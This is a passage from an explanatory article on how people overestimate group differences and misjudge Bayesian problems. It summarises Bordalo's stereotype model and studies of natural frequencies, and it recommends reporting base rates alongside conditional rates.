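In one version of the model, people multiply each feature's true share by its ratio raised to a power θ, then rescale the results to add up to 100%. Suppose that 10% of Irish people and 1% of others have red hair. The ratio is 10 for red hair (10% ÷ 1%) and 0.91 for any other colour (90% ÷ 99%). If θ is 0, people correctly judge that 10% of the Irish are red-haired. If θ is 0.5, they judge that 27% are, and if θ is 1, 55%.

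Bordalo and colleagues stress that this is different from reversing a conditional probability. If 1 person in 1,000 were Irish, only about 1% of red-haired people would be Irish, so someone who confused the two probabilities would underestimate how common red hair is among the Irish.

One experiment tested the idea by showing 301 people cartoons of 25 girls and 25 boys for 15 seconds. Thirteen of the girls wore purple T-shirts and 12 wore green. In one condition, the boys wore the same mix of colours. In the other, the boys' green shirts were changed to blue, so that only girls wore green and only boys wore blue. In the first condition, 35% of people picked a group's less common colour as its most common one, compared with 46% in the second, although the girls' shirts were the same in both. Similar experiments with 741 people in six samples found an average effect of 9 percentage points,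 and the effect was in the predicted direction in five of the samples.

The experiments show that changing the comparison group can change what people believe about a group. They are weaker evidence of how large the distortion is elsewhere, because the true counts differed by only one shirt and the mistake was easy to make. For illustration, 18% of the international juniors succeeded, compared with 0.44% of other athletes. Under the model, if θ were 0.5, people who had once known the juniors' true success rate would put it at 61%.

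The model also predicts that people will exaggerate an average difference when they notice a difference in the top tail. In 2013, boys were twice as likely as girls to get a perfect score on the SAT's mathematics section, but boys averaged 531 out of 800 and girls 499, and the two distributions overlapped almost completely. Bordalo and colleagues suggest that the gap at the top contributes to the belief that girls in general are much worse at mathematics. A writer who reports a ratio from the tail should therefore report the averages too.

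### Counting people

The best-known remedy is to replace percentages with *natural frequencies*, which are counts of people from a single starting group. In 1995, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage gave people standard Bayesian problems in both forms. *The effects of mental steps and compatibility on Bayesian reasoning* gives the counts below from their data.

| | Percentages | Natural frequencies |
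|---|---|---|
| Have the disease | 1% | 10 of 1,000 people |
| Test positive, among those with it | 80% | 8 of the 10 |
| Test positive, among those without it | 9.6% | 95 of the other 990 |
| Chance of disease after a positive test | 0.01 × 0.8 / (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.096) | 8 / (8 + 95) |

Both calculations give 7.8%, but the second takes only one addition and one division. The reader doesn't have to remember the base rate, because the 8 and the 95 already reflect how many people are ill and how many are healthy. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* (Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson, 2026) describes two rival accounts of why counts help. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage argued that human minds evolved to handle counts of events, while others argue that counts make it obvious which group is a subset of which. If the second account is right, a good diagram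 should help too, and Fenwick and colleagues report that visual aids improve accuracy.

Rewriting each percentage as a fraction is not enough. Collins (2022), in *Explaining base rate neglect*, points out that if "900 in 1,000" and "90 in 1,000" each refer to a separate thousand, they are just restated probabilities. The reader would still have to factor in the base rate.

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's format substantially increased the share of correct answers. In another of their studies, which Collins cites, the share among physicians rose from 10% to 46%, which is better than usual. McDowell and Jacobs (2016) tried to reconcile twenty years of research with a meta-analysis, *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective*. According to Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, it found that an average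 of 4% of people answered correctly with percentages and 24% with natural frequencies, a sixfold increase that still left 76% with the wrong answer.

Weber and colleagues found that many people who gave wrong answers had converted the counts back into probabilities and then failed at the harder calculation. They blame years of school exercises that taught probabilities as the proper method. Difficulty with numbers is another obstacle. Chapman and Liu (2009), in *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, tested 342 college students and found that natural frequencies helped mainly those who were good with numbers.

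Recent studies find somewhat higher success rates, but still many errors. Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese (2025), in *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, had 167 medical students and 162 psychology students solve one problem in natural frequencies and in odds with likelihood ratios. 36% were right with natural frequencies and 22% with odds. The most common error with natural frequencies was to give the sensitivity as the answer. Students did better with odds when they had to combine two positive tests, because likelihood ratios simply multiply, but only 11% succeeded with odds and 5% with natural frequencies.

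In *Repeated exposure rivals lightweight training in Bayesian inference*, Pighin, Ghin and Tentori (2026) gave 256 British adults natural-frequency problems. Some practised with highlighted text or an animation and learned whether each answer was right, while others only solved more problems. All groups improved, and the training had no consistent advantage over plain practice. Most of the gain remained eight to ten days later, and it carried over from questions about positive test results to questions about negative ones, and vice versa, in people who had practised on only one kind. Memory may explain some of the gain, since the later tests reused the original four problems and the new questions had the same four correct answers.

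*Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* (Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel, 2026) used percentages, the form in which doctors usually see such figures, and asked 30 physicians and 56 students how certain they were of their answers. On a score that combined accuracy with certainty, the physicians did not do significantly better than the students. The average score in both groups was negative, meaning confident wrong answers outweighed confident right ones.

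| Study | Format | Share who answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| McDowell and Jacobs, meta-analysis | Percentages | 96% |
| McDowell and Jacobs, meta-analysis | Natural frequencies | 76% |
| Schulz and colleagues | Odds and likelihood ratios | 78% |
| Schulz and colleagues | Natural frequencies | 64% |
| Pighin and colleagues, first attempt | Natural frequencies | 51–69%, depending on the group |
| Pighin and colleagues, 8–10 days after practice | Natural frequencies | 33–46%, depending on the group |
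| Hefter and colleagues | Percentages | 65–93%, depending on the question |

A writer should therefore use natural frequencies and also do the final division for the reader. All these tests asked people to calculate the answer, but a report can state it.

The format also affects how good a predictor seems. Schulz and colleagues' students rated the same test as more accurate when they read that a positive result raises the odds eightfold than when they read the counts (median ratings of 8 and −12 on a slider). But counts can also make readers underrate a predictor. In the breast screening example, about 4 of every 104 women with a positive result have cancer, which the Significance article acknowledges might make screening look pointless. Readers need both the ratio and the proportion of positive results that are correct to avoid overrating a predictor or dismissing it.

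### A statement with four numbers

For the reconstructed championship data, a complete statement could read:

> Of every 10,000 athletes, about 61 become senior internationals (0.6%). About 95 of the 10,000 compete internationally as juniors, and 17 of those 95 become senior internationals (18%). Of the other 9,905 athletes, 44 become senior internationals (0.4%). So 44 of the 61 senior internationals (72%) never competed internationally as juniors. These are estimates, and the overall rate of 0.6% could be from about 0.4% to 1%.

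The four percentages are the base rate, the chance of the outcome with the trait, the chance without it, and the share of cases that lack the trait. If the trait makes any difference, any three of them determine the fourth. But few readers will do that calculation, and rounding can make the result inaccurate. For example, the rounded figures 0.6%, 18% and 0.4% give 66% for the share of cases that lack the trait, instead of 72%.

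If the writer leaves out the 18% rate for athletes with junior success, that success looks trivial, because the rate for athletes without it (0.4%) is so close to the rate for everyone (0.6%). If the writer replaces the 18% with "41 times as likely", readers may imagine that most of these juniors succeed.

If the 0.4% is left out, readers have no other group to compare the 18% with, so the trait looks like a poor predictor. The base rate is a fair substitute for the rate among athletes without the trait only because so few athletes have it. For a more common trait such as HLA-B27, using the base rate would hide most of the difference.

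If a report leaves out that 72% of senior internationals had no junior success, a selector may treat junior success as a requirement. Successful juniors have an 18% chance of becoming senior internationals, compared with 0.4% for everyone else, which seems to justify restricting the programme to successful juniors. That restriction would exclude 44 of the 61 future senior internationals.

Without the base rate, readers may assume that the 18% holds for junior success in any sport or country. A different base rate would change the figure, as it did at Vrieze's two clinics.
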